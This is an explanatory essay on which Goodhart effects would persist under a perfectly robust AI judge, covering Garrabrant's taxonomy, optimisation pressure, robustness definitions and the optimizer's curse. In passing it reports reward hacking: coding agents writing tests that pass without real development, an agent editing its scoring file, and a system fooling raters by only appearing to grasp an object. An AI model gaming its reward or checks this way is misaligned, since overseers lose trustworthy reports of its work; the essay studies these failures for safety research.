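# Which forms of Goodhart's law would remain under a perfectly adversarially robust proxy

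## What are the four Goodhart effects?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and machine learning researchers now apply it to training or choosing AI systems by their scores. Nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, so researchers use a judge, meaning any model or person whose score stands in for what people want. One common judge is a reward model, which learns from human preferences and then scores another model's answers during training. If the training pushes hard enough, the trained model may find answers that the judge rates highly and that people dislike. Some researchers respond by hardening the judge against inputs that trick it. Whether it would be safe to optimise the score of a judge that nothing could fool depends on why measures fail under optimisation,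 and they fail in at least four ways.

The law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked at the Bank of England. His *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of his 1975 paper, examined Britain's troubled experience after the authorities changed their approach to monetary management in 1971. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, apparently by Goodhart himself, describes how central banks adopted monetary targets in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each tended to pick the monetary aggregate that had moved most steadily with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant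 this as a "humorous, throwaway line". The better-known wording, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" when it becomes a target, comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Let V be the true value of a candidate, which is what the person doing the optimising wants, expressed as a number. Let U be the proxy, the score that person can measure. Let X be the error in the proxy, so that U = V + X. If a judge gives an answer 8 and the answer is really worth 6, then X is 2. The error can be random noise, a systematic bias or the result of somebody's deceit, and the four effects differ mainly in how large values of X come about.

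Scott Garrabrant proposed the four effects in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes them in more detail. The basketball examples below come from Garrabrant's post and also appear in *New paper*, where the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research group, announced the 2018 paper.

A regressional effect occurs because selecting for a high score selects for both the true value V and the error X. The top-ranked candidate is probably good, but its error is probably also favourable, so its true value tends to fall short of its score. For example, height helps in basketball, but the best player at the time of the post was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not have been as good.

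An extremal effect occurs when very high scores arise in circumstances unlike those in which anyone has compared the score with the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), owed his height to a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so a rule that predicts basketball ability from height across the ordinary range would have greatly overestimated his ability.

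A causal effect occurs when someone raises the proxy, U, by some means other than raising the goal, V. U and V may correlate because V causes U or because a third factor causes both. In either case, raising U directly can leave V unchanged. Here the basketball example is reversed, with skill as the proxy and height as the goal. Someone who wants to be taller notices that skilled players are tall and starts practising, which improves their skill but doesn't make them taller.

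An adversarial effect occurs when another agent with a goal W knows which proxy the optimiser uses and makes high U coincide with high W. Because V and W compete for the same resources, this tends to break the connection between U and V. For example, aspiring professionals who know that scouts want tall players might lie about their height. Garrabrant regards this as the main mechanism behind the original law, and *Goodhart's law* partly supports him, saying that people under a target change their behaviour to meet it. It adds that the authorities who set the target may also want to claim success, and may not intervene when they see someone manipulating the figures.

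Under both regressional and extremal effects, the candidate with the highest U has a disappointing V, but the two effects call for different responses. If the effect is purely regressional and the noise is well behaved (normally distributed, say), a higher U still predicts a higher V, and Garrabrant's advice is still to take the candidate with the highest U. Under an extremal effect, further optimisation can make V worse. His mathematical example starts with a bell-shaped joint distribution in which U and V correlate, then keeps only the points inside a large disc around the origin. Without the disc, only the regressional effect would remain. With a correlation of 0.8 and a radius of 10 standard deviations, typical V at first rises by about 0.8 for each unit of U. That line reaches the edge of the disc near U = 7.8 and V = 6.2. At U = 9 no point in the disc has V above about 4.4, and at U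 = 10 the only point left has V = 0.

Other writers use these terms a little differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper about AI agents that satisfy a check without doing the work, illustrates the regressional effect with a coding agent that is under heavy pressure to "make it fast" and produces fast but unmaintainable code. This looks extremal under Garrabrant's definitions, because the ordinary correlation between speed and quality fails when the pressure for speed is extreme.

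*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticizes the taxonomy on three grounds: the adversarial category is too broad, regressional effects do not seem to be what the original law was about, and the scheme mixes definitions in terms of statistics with one in terms of agents. The critic was least sure of the third complaint and has since mostly accepted the mixed definitions, but the complaint has some merit. Manheim and Garrabrant say that agents with other goals can cause any of the other effects. The adversarial label therefore identifies who causes a failure, while the other labels describe how it happens, so a single failure can be both adversarial and one of the other types. For example, the player who lies about his height changes the proxy without changing the goal, which makes the failure causal, and he does it for his own purposes, which makes it adversarial as well.

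### Selection and intervention

Selection means choosing among existing candidates by their score without altering them, as when a coach measures the recruits and keeps the tallest. Intervention means acting on the world so that the score changes, as when a coach hands out thick-soled shoes before measuring, which raises the recruits' measured heights but doesn't make the team play better. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that selection is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects, but that a causal effect requires the optimiser to intervene.

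Garrabrant's test for causal effects is that they go away if one samples a world in which the proxy is already high, instead of making it high. Practising basketball does not make a person taller, but people who are already skilled at basketball are taller than average, as the correlation predicts. In another of Garrabrant's examples, someone picks an algorithm by its results on test inputs, hoping it will do well on random ones. Causal effects cannot arise here because picking an algorithm does not change how it performs.

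Some failures that are naturally described as causal are not causal under this test. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, suppose that informative answers tend to be both better and longer. A reward model trained on such answers may learn to give credit for length, and selecting by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. They call this causal, but it involves no intervention. The long answers were already among the candidates, so the failure occurs even under pure sampling. Manheim and Garrabrant would class such an overlooked common cause as a worse regressional effect, or as an extremal one. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since Gao and colleagues expect the case to behave much like a regressional effect in their experiments.

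In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of a causal Goodhart effect, because most AI systems did not act in settings where it could arise. Coding agents now provide one. Unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, normally result from careful development. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* describes a language model that, when a user asks for tests, writes ones that pass without any of the development effort that made tests a good sign.

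### Three ways of applying pressure

The size of an effect depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised. Researchers usually optimise in one of three ways, and often compare them using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a model's outputs, it is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

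Best-of-n is the simplest method. A model produces n candidates, the judge scores them, and the optimiser keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues calculate how far this moves the distribution with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. If ties never occur, a candidate that outscores a fraction q of the model's outputs becomes n·qⁿ⁻¹ times as likely under best-of-n as before, and averaging the logarithm of that factor gives the formula. The result is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest value they tried, so sixty times as many samples add only about four nats.

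Conditioning on a threshold is the version most convenient for proving theorems. The optimiser accepts every candidate with U ≥ c, and the question is how the average true value of the accepted candidates, E[V | U ≥ c], changes as the cut-off c rises. Manheim and Garrabrant define selection this way. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sets the cut-off at a quantile of the score, so the optimiser keeps the top fraction p of candidates. This moves the distribution by log(1/p) nats, so keeping the top one in a thousand moves it by about 6.9 nats, slightly more than best-of-1,000 does.

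Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual arrangement for language models. The policy, which is the model in training, writes responses; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm updates the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A reference model, typically the policy as it stood before this training, supplies a KL penalty, which charges the policy for drifting away from it. In symbols, the training tries to maximise

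E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ the reference model, and β the price of drift. A small β means strong pressure. When a best policy exists, it gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(U/β), so the penalty never rules a response out. It sets the rate at which a higher score can make up for a lower starting probability.

Best-of-n and threshold conditioning are forms of selection. Reinforcement learning can be selection or intervention. If each response is a piece of text with a fixed score and a fixed true value, training only shifts probability towards responses the reference model could already have given, which amounts to selection. An agent that acts during training can also intervene, for instance by editing the file that computes its score.

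However, KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true score and to start lowering it. They point out that a policy can change a lot in ways that don't affect the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

### Heavy and light tails

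Strong optimization pressure selects rare candidates, so its effect depends on how common very large errors are. A quantity X has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, for every λ > 0, the product e^(λt) · P(X > t) grows without bound as t increases. A tail is light if this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential.

Adult height has a light tail. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was only about one and a half times as tall as an average man, and adding him to a hundred men of average height would raise the mean by roughly a centimetre. Wealth has a heavy tail. The richest people own more than a million times the average, and one of them would own nearly all the wealth in a group with a hundred people of average wealth. If a light tail follows P(X > t) = e^(−t), a value above 20 is about 22,000 times rarer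 than a value above 10, but if a heavy tail follows P(X > t) = 1/t², it is only four times rarer.

The exponential is a natural dividing line because of the factor exp(U/β) in penalised reinforcement learning. If the score has a light upper tail under the reference model, extreme scores become rare fast enough to offset that factor, at least when β is large enough, but if the tail is heavy, no value of β is large enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, base their analysis of the KL penalty on this distinction, applied to the error in the reward. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward could have heavy tails, since these are common in real-world applications.

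## What counts as a perfectly robust proxy?

Many plans for making AI systems safe use one machine learning system to train or check another. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that these plans will fail if the main system can exploit its helpers. For example, if a reward model overrates some responses, the main system can score well in training by producing them. The main system need not intend to deceive anyone, because even a simple optimisation process can find these errors.

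FAR.AI judged the risk by how able the main system is to exploit the helper and how much incentive it has to do so. It rated reinforcement learning against a reward model as high risk because the helper supplies the training signal. It also gave a high risk rating to scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. It rated imitation learning, in which a system copies demonstrations, as low to medium risk, but this method is limited to around human performance. These ratings are subjective. The claim that helpers are exploitable has stronger support. As far as FAR.AI knew in 2023, no machine learning system that solved a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack, and even superhuman Go programs lost to opponents trained to beat them.

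One reply is that people can keep correcting the reward model during training. FAR.AI accepts that this helps if people notice the exploits in time. But the main system may find exploits faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people too.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) concludes that learned reward functions must be adversarially robust. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes adversarial robustness as one instance of Goodhart's law. If these papers are right, a robust proxy should remove at least part of the Goodhart problem, but how much depends on what "robust" means.

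FAR.AI deliberately sets a low standard, counting adversarial robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. An attacker could still permanently trick a system into giving away 10% more in a trade. An attacker could also temporarily divert most of a system's resources, as long as the damage did not last and the attacker eventually ran out of exploits. Even so, FAR.AI gave only a 20% chance that researchers would meet this standard before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would meet it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would.

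A proxy can meet this standard if its exploits are too hard to find, or if attackers can find them but do only limited damage. These two conditions are distinct from each other and from robustness to small changes in an input, which is the kind researchers have studied most.

### Small-change robustness

*Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, gives a well-known example. An image model correctly identifies a picture of a cat. Someone then alters the picture too slightly for people to notice, and the model becomes 99% confident that it shows guacamole.

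A judge has small-change robustness if its score barely moves when the input changes slightly:

|U(x′) − U(x)| ≤ η whenever d(x, x′) ≤ δ.

Here x is an input like those in the training data, x′ is an altered version of it, d measures the size of the alteration, and δ and η are small numbers. For a judge of essays, d could be the number of changed words. With δ = 1 and η = 0.1, changing one word would never move the score by more than 0.1.

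The true value V does not appear in this condition. A judge that gives every essay 8 out of 10, regardless of quality, satisfies it.

The condition also doesn't constrain the proxy on inputs far from the training data, so the judge can give any score to an essay that differs from every training essay by more than δ. Requiring the condition to hold around every possible essay would not help much, because small changes in score add up. If each changed word can move the score by 0.1, changing sixty words can raise it from 2 to 8.

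Real attackers often have no reason to keep their changes small. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who must make undetectable changes from those who only need to preserve some content, and from those who can submit anything they like. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match, for example, can visibly crop the picture to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, because viewers will put up with the cropping as long as they can still enjoy the fight. A language model in training has more freedom still, even under a KL penalty, because it doesn't have to stay close to a particular starting text.

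Unrestricted adversarial examples are inputs that fool a model, with no limit on the size of the change. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) defines them as all realistic-looking images that a classifier and a human label differently, including those made by small changes. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm that adapts to the classifier under attack to generate such inputs, which fooled classifiers that were robust to small changes.

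*SCOOTER* (2025) describes discussions of unrestricted examples as imprecise and proposes a narrower definition, which drops the usual limits on the size of a change but still requires the change to be imperceptible. This is too narrow for a proxy under optimisation, because a response can exploit a reward model even if it looks obviously bad to a person. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about malware, which can get past a detector without resembling any harmless program.

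### Judges that are too insensitive

Robustness to small changes can even make a judge worse. Suppose an answer correctly warns a patient not to take a drug with alcohol, and the judge correctly gives it 8. Deleting "not" lowers the answer's true value to, say, 1. If changing one word can move the score by at most 0.1, the judge must still give the answer at least 7.9, which overrates it by at least 6.9.

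Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this kind of insensitivity excessive invariance. They built an image classifier that can run backwards, from its internal representation to a picture. Only part of the representation determines the classifier's answer. They took that part from one image and the rest from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as it gave the first. A related attack on a standard image classifier produced nearly the same result.

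Good performance on ordinary data does not rule this out. In a simpler test, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of two spheres a point lay on, one with ten times the radius of the other. It reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer. They attributed much of this failure to the standard training objective, which rewards a classifier for finding features that predict the label but not for using all the features that matter.

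*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that training for robustness to small changes can make excessive invariance worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why. A handwritten 3 can be changed into a different digit, say a 5, and δ* is the size of the smallest change that does this. Simple measures of distance don't match human perception, so some changes larger than δ* still leave a recognisable 3. A classifier robust only to changes smaller than δ* may get some of those harmless larger changes wrong, but one robust to changes larger than δ* must call the 5 a 3. A better measure of distance would avoid this dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always fits the true labels is as hard as solving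 the classification task perfectly.

Tramèr and colleagues also ran tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One classifier had a proof that it would label 87% of the test images correctly even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They edited 50 images by hand, within that limit, to look like other digits. The classifier matched people's labels on only 12% of them. On 100 images altered by a program, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original labels would still be right after the changes.

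Every robust classifier in the comparison did worse than an undefended one on the altered images that people had relabelled. Classifiers trained to withstand larger changes were more vulnerable. Shifting and rotating the training images reduced the problem but did not remove it. These experiments used images of digits, so they do not measure how common the problem is among judges of text. However, the argument behind them only requires that a small change can greatly alter the true value, and deleting "not" from a sentence can do that.

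An insensitive judge gives the better and worse versions of an answer the same score, so it directly favours neither. If bad versions are easier to produce or more numerous, an optimiser will usually end up with a bad one.

### Uniform robustness

Uniform robustness compares the score with the true value directly. A judge has it if

U(x) − V(x) ≤ ε for every x in D,

where D is the domain, the set of inputs that the guarantee covers, and ε is the largest error anyone is willing to tolerate. In other words, no input in the domain is overrated.

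*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that sets a similar standard for image classifiers. A classifier has to label pictures as a bird or a bicycle, and it may abstain. Attackers can inspect all of its code and submit any picture that a panel of people unanimously recognises as one or the other. They can alter an existing picture by any amount or create a new one. A single wrong label defeats the classifier.

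Classifiers in this contest can abstain on every picture an attacker submits. A judge can similarly give a low score when in doubt, because the condition above limits only overrating. But that condition alone is too weak, since a useless judge that gives everything the lowest possible score would meet it. Brown and colleagues deal with the same problem by requiring classifiers to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly.

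### What the guarantee is worth

Suppose first that the judge is accurate in both directions, so that |U − V| ≤ ε everywhere in the domain. Let x̂ be the candidate with the highest score and x* the one with the highest true value. Then

V(x̂) ≥ U(x̂) − ε ≥ U(x*) − ε ≥ V(x*) − 2ε.

The first step holds because the judge overrates x̂ by at most ε, the second because x̂ has the highest score, and the third because the judge underrates x* by at most ε. The chosen candidate is therefore within 2ε of the best.

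Suppose the judge's score is always within ε = 0.1 of a candidate's true value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best candidate is worth 0.80, but the judge scores it at 0.70. Another is worth 0.61, but the judge scores it at 0.71, so the optimiser selects it. The loss is 0.19, and it could never be more than 2ε, or 0.20.

This bound holds however hard anyone optimises. By the same argument, if one candidate scores at least as high as another, its true value is at most 2ε lower. Further optimisation can therefore still reduce true value, but never by more than 0.20 in total. This guarantee is informative only when the candidates' true values differ by more than that. If they all lie between 0.75 and 0.85, for example, even the worst candidate is already within 0.10 of the best.

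Now suppose that only U − V ≤ ε holds, which is all that uniform robustness requires. The first step of the argument survives:

V(x̂) ≥ U(x̂) − ε.

If the winner scores 0.65, it is worth at least 0.55. But the judge may have given 0.30 to a candidate worth 0.95, and the optimiser could not detect the error. If the winner is worth exactly 0.55, the regret, meaning the shortfall from the best available candidate, is 0.40.

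The regret still has a limit, which comes from keeping track of how far the judge underrates the best candidate:

V(x*) − V(x̂) ≤ [V(x*) − U(x*)] + ε.

If the judge underrates the best candidate by only 0.05, the regret is at most 0.15, even if it badly underrates everything else. So for a good result, the judge must avoid overrating any candidate but only has to recognise one excellent one.

The objection that a perfectly robust proxy is just the true value under another name is fair if robustness means accuracy in both directions. Such a judge measures V to within ε everywhere, so optimising its score is unsurprisingly safe. The objection is weaker for a judge that only avoids overrating, which can be a much cruder measure of V. That judge is still very hard to build, because one overrated input anywhere in the domain breaks the guarantee. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding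 all confident mistakes may only be possible for a limited set of unambiguous tasks.

### Search-limited robustness

A weaker requirement is that overrated inputs may exist as long as nobody can find them. For every searcher with budget B,

P(the searcher finds an x in D with U(x) − V(x) > ε) ≤ α,

where α is a negligible probability. The budget can limit computing time, the number of times the searcher can consult the judge, or both.

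In cryptography, likewise, a cipher always has a key that unlocks the message, and the cipher is secure if finding the key takes too long. FAR.AI gives the example of the Data Encryption Standard, which dates from 1975 and was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, has withstood attack since 2001. A machine that tries a trillion keys a second could try all of the older standard's 56-bit keys in about 20 hours. The newer standard's shortest keys have 128 bits, and the same machine would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

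Suppose a judge scores essays accurately but gives full marks to any essay containing a particular 128-bit code. It is not uniformly robust, because a terrible essay with the code gets full marks. But someone who could only submit essays and see the scores would practically never guess the code. Someone who could read the judge's program might find it immediately, so the definition also has to specify what the searcher can see. Brown and colleagues give attackers full access because they want classifiers that make no confident mistakes, not just classifiers whose mistakes are hard to find. But their main prize goes to the first classifier to survive 90 days of attacks, and surviving is direct evidence only that its mistakes are hard to find.

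The budget must cover the optimiser as well as malicious outsiders. If one in a billion of a model's responses is overrated, best-of-1,000 will draw such a response about one time in a million, but best-of-a-billion will do so about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can find exploits with far fewer samples if the judge rewards partial progress, because each update builds on the previous high-scoring responses. This can happen with a judge that gives a little more credit for each flattering phrase, but not with the secret code, because a nearly correct code earns nothing extra.

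If the optimiser stays within the budget, the option it chooses is worth at least that option's score minus ε, except with probability α. This guarantee is nearly as good as the one from uniform robustness, unless the rare failures are enormous. FAR.AI's standard for solving robustness is roughly this definition with ε set to the size of a catastrophe.

It is hard to know whether a judge meets this standard. Confidence in the Advanced Encryption Standard rests on more than two decades of failed attacks by experts. FAR.AI judged in 2023 that defences for machine learning systems had either been broken or not yet been seriously attacked.

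### The record and the world

All of these definitions depend on the domain, and it is easy to choose a domain that is too small. A judge reads a record, such as a text, a photograph or a log of an agent's actions, but what people want usually depends on the actual state of the world. FAR.AI mentions a case in which training produced a system that fooled people by only appearing to grasp an object.

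Suppose a photograph looks the same whether a robot hand is holding a ball, which is worth 1, or hovering between the ball and the camera, which is worth 0. The judge sees only the photograph, so it must give both states the same score, u. To be accurate in both directions, u must be within ε of both 1 and 0, which is impossible if ε is less than 0.5. In general, ε must be at least half the difference in true value between any two states that produce the same record.

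With ε = 0.1, the judge can still avoid overrating by giving the photograph at most 0.1, since the hand might be hovering. But it would then underrate every genuine grasp that looks like this by at least 0.9. To be uniformly robust over states of the world, a judge must score each record no more than ε above the true value of the worst state that could have produced it.

Robustness over records is much easier to achieve. One could define the value of a photograph as the average value of the states that normally produce it. If 95% of the photographs that appear to show a grasp come from real grasps, the correct score for such a photograph is 0.95, and a judge that gives 0.95 has no error over records. But if hovering is easier than grasping, an optimiser may learn to hover every time. It will then keep scoring 0.95 without grasping anything, even though the judge scores each photograph correctly.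 Tampering with the camera could have the same result.

In the bird-or-bicycle contest, the correct label also depends on the photograph rather than the object photographed. If a photograph shows a convincing plastic bird, the panel will call it a bird, and a classifier that agrees has made no mistake. That is fine for labelling pictures, but a wildlife count made this way could include plastic birds. Gilmer and colleagues make the related point that research on labelling errors may be missing something important about a system's security if an attacker has an easier way to succeed without causing such an error.

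This problem differs from excessive invariance, where the judge's input contains a relevant difference that doesn't affect its output, so better training might correct the error. When two states of the world produce identical records, no amount of training will help the judge distinguish them. It needs more information, such as the view from a second camera at the side of the robot. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest something similar for self-driving cars, where comparing images from several cameras could reveal that one has been manipulated. An extra camera reduces the number of states that fit each record, though rarely to one. For example, a side view could show that the hand is touching the ball, but perhaps not that its grip is firm enough to lift it.

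## Does selection on a noisy score still overstate true value?

A judge that sees only part of what matters has to estimate the rest, so its scores contain errors even if nobody is trying to fool it. Suppose these errors average zero and don't depend on how good a candidate is, and very large ones are extremely rare. The candidate with the highest score will still tend to be worse than its score suggests, which is the simplest form of the regressional effect.

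Let the true value V and the error X be independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero, and let their standard deviations be σV and σX. Among candidates with a score of u, the average true value is

E[V | U = u] = k·u, where k = σV² / (σV² + σX²).

To see why, we can split V into k·U and a remainder, R = V − k·U. The covariance of V and U is σV², and the variance of U is σV² + σX². The covariance of R and U is therefore σV² − k(σV² + σX²), which is zero because k = σV²/(σV² + σX²). Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so R still averages zero when we know that U = u. The expected value of V given U = u is therefore k·u.

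The fraction k is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. If σV = 1 and σX = 0.5, then k = 1/1.25 = 0.8, so a candidate that scores 2 has an average true value of 1.6, and noise accounts for the other 0.4 on average.

### The best of a thousand

Suppose we draw 1,000 candidates and keep the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.118, and the largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The selected candidate therefore has an average score of about 3.62 and an average true value of 0.8 times that, or about 2.90. The highest true value in the batch is about 3.24 on average.

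In these numbers, the overstatement (the gap between the winner's score and its true value) is about 0.72, and the regret is about 0.34. The table gives the averages for batches of different sizes.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value in the batch | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 2.51 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
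| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 3.24 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.44 | 3.85 | 0.86 | 0.41 |

Both shortfalls grow as the batch gets larger, but the winner's true value grows too. At every batch size, the winner's average true value is 89% of the best candidate's, because the correlation between U and V is 0.89.

None of this requires an adversary. The errors exist before anyone looks at the scores, and choosing the highest score favours candidates whose errors happen to be positive. This can happen even if the judge doesn't reliably overrate any input. For example, a judge could work out the exact true value of every answer and then add a random number, freshly drawn each time, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. An attacker could never find an answer that this judge overrates on average. Best-of-1,000 would still overstate the winner's value by an average of 0.72, because the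 winner usually had a lucky draw. Scoring the winner again would reveal this, since its second score would average 2.90. Rescoring would not reveal the error if the judge always gave the same answer the same score.

Gao and colleagues prove a slightly more general version of the formula for E[V | U = u] that allows V and X to have nonzero means. It also covers non-normal errors, as long as V is normal and the errors stay within a small distance of their mean. For non-normal errors the formula is approximate, but it becomes more accurate as the errors shrink. Gao and colleagues infer that if this were the only Goodhart effect, true value would always rise with the score. In their experiments true value eventually fell, so they conclude that either the noise had some other distribution or another effect was present.

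A higher score can mean a worse answer on average even when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Suppose a judge marks half of its subjects accurately and the other half poorly, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the first half and 3 on the second. True values have a standard deviation of 1 in both halves. Answers that score 2 then have an average true value of 0.82, but answers that score 3 have an average of only 0.44, because about 95% of them are on subjects the judge marks poorly.

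### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this overstatement the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler (2006). *The Optimizer’s Curse* shows that if analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate, it will on average be worth less than they estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

In their simplest example, reproduced on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With thirty options, it would average about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. There is no regret in either case, because all the options are equally good.

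Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values and varied the gap between them. Their *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) replaced the overstatements they first published, which were wrong. With a gap of 1, the overstatement is 0.54, not the 0.22 first published, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. A wrong pick is worth at least 1 less than the best option, so the average regret is at least 0.27. With a gap of 3, the overstatement falls to 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time. Overstatement is greatest when the options are equally good and regret is zero, and it shrinks as the gaps become too large for errors in the estimates to change which option ranks first.

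### What uniform robustness changes

Uniform robustness caps the average overstatement at ε, but the overstatement can come very close to that cap. Suppose 1,000 answers are all worth 0.60 and the judge's errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. This judge is uniformly robust with ε = 0.1, yet the highest-scoring answer is overrated by 0.0998 on average.

The same judge overstates the winner by less when the candidates differ more in true value. If true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives an average error of about 0.01 for a candidate scoring 3. High scores then mostly reflect high quality, because the errors are too small to lift an ordinary candidate to the top.

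Subtracting 0.1 from every score would guarantee that the judge never overrates an answer, but it would also make the judge underrate answers by 0.1 on average. The same candidate would still win. Regret depends only on which candidate wins, whereas overstatement also depends on the score it receives, so reducing one need not reduce the other.

### Noise around the truth and noise around the score

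The examples so far mostly assume that the error is independent of the true value. Statisticians call this classical error and contrast it with Berkson error, which is independent of the measurement instead. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* illustrates the difference with workers exposed to a hazard. If each worker carries a measuring device, the readings scatter around that worker's true exposure. This is classical error, which makes measurements vary more than the true values. If researchers instead assign every worker in a group the same estimated exposure, their true exposures scatter around that estimate. This is Berkson error, and here the true values vary more than the measurements.

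For a judge, the two kinds of error correspond to two meanings of "right on average":

- Classical: E[U | V = v] = v. Answers worth 3 receive an average score of 3.
- Berkson: E[V | U = u] = u. Answers that score 3 are worth 3 on average.

No judge that makes errors can satisfy both conditions. The classical condition implies E[UV] = E[V²], and the Berkson condition implies E[UV] = E[U²]. If both hold, the average squared error, E[U²] − 2E[UV] + E[V²], is zero.

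Someone choosing by score needs the Berkson condition to hold, because they know the scores but not the true values. Smith and Winkler make the same point about an executive whose analysts give her estimates that are unbiased given the true values. When she decides, she knows only the estimates.

Their remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, meaning a distribution that describes how true values varied before anyone estimated them. With normal noise this simply pulls every score towards the average. *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health* gives the formula that statisticians use:

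corrected score = (1 − k) · average + k · original score.

In the best-of-1,000 example, the average is zero and k is 0.8, so the correction lowers the winner's score from 3.62 to 2.90. That equals the winner's true value on average, so the score no longer overstates it. But multiplying every score by 0.8 doesn't change their order, so the same candidate wins and the regret is still 0.34. The corrected judge also underrates excellent candidates, giving those worth 3 an average score of 2.4.

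The same reasoning works for noise with any distribution. Suppose a judge scores each candidate at its expected true value given everything the judge sees, which is the average true value of all candidates that look the same to the judge. Choosing candidates by score then cannot make the scores overstate true value on average, because the choice uses only information already used to set the scores.

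Judges can acquire this property through training. *Berkson Error* (2026) explains that predictions from a regression have Berkson error by construction, because the part of the truth that the regression fails to predict is independent of the prediction. In *Generalized measurement error*, Kroc (2023) argues that a generalised form of Berkson error captures what it means to be an expert assessor. On this view, we can take an expert's ratings at face value even if they are imprecise.

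Regret remains even with such a judge because the judge's information is incomplete. With the same information, no one can do better on average than by choosing the highest corrected score. Better information reduces the regret. If every candidate in the best-of-1,000 example received two scores with independent errors, choosing by their average would cut the regret from 0.34 to 0.19.

### What the correction needs

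Smith and Winkler's remedy depends on the prior, and readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, which recommends the remedy, asked where that prior was supposed to come from. In the best-of-1,000 example, true values have a standard deviation of 1. If the judge's correction assumed 2, it would multiply scores by 0.94 instead of 0.8 and still overstate the winner's value by 0.51. If it assumed 0.5, it would halve every score and understate the winner's value by 1.09. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) warns that the correction loses its guarantee when the assumed prior is wrong, and that some bias usually remains in practice.

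One partial answer is to estimate the prior from the candidates themselves, using what statisticians call a hierarchical model. One of those readers proposed a game that shows how this can work. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each has a label. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine are each off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine of those boxes hold 45 coins, so someone who picks the box with the highest label, 60, gets 15 fewer coins than the label shows and 5 fewer than the box marked 50 contains.

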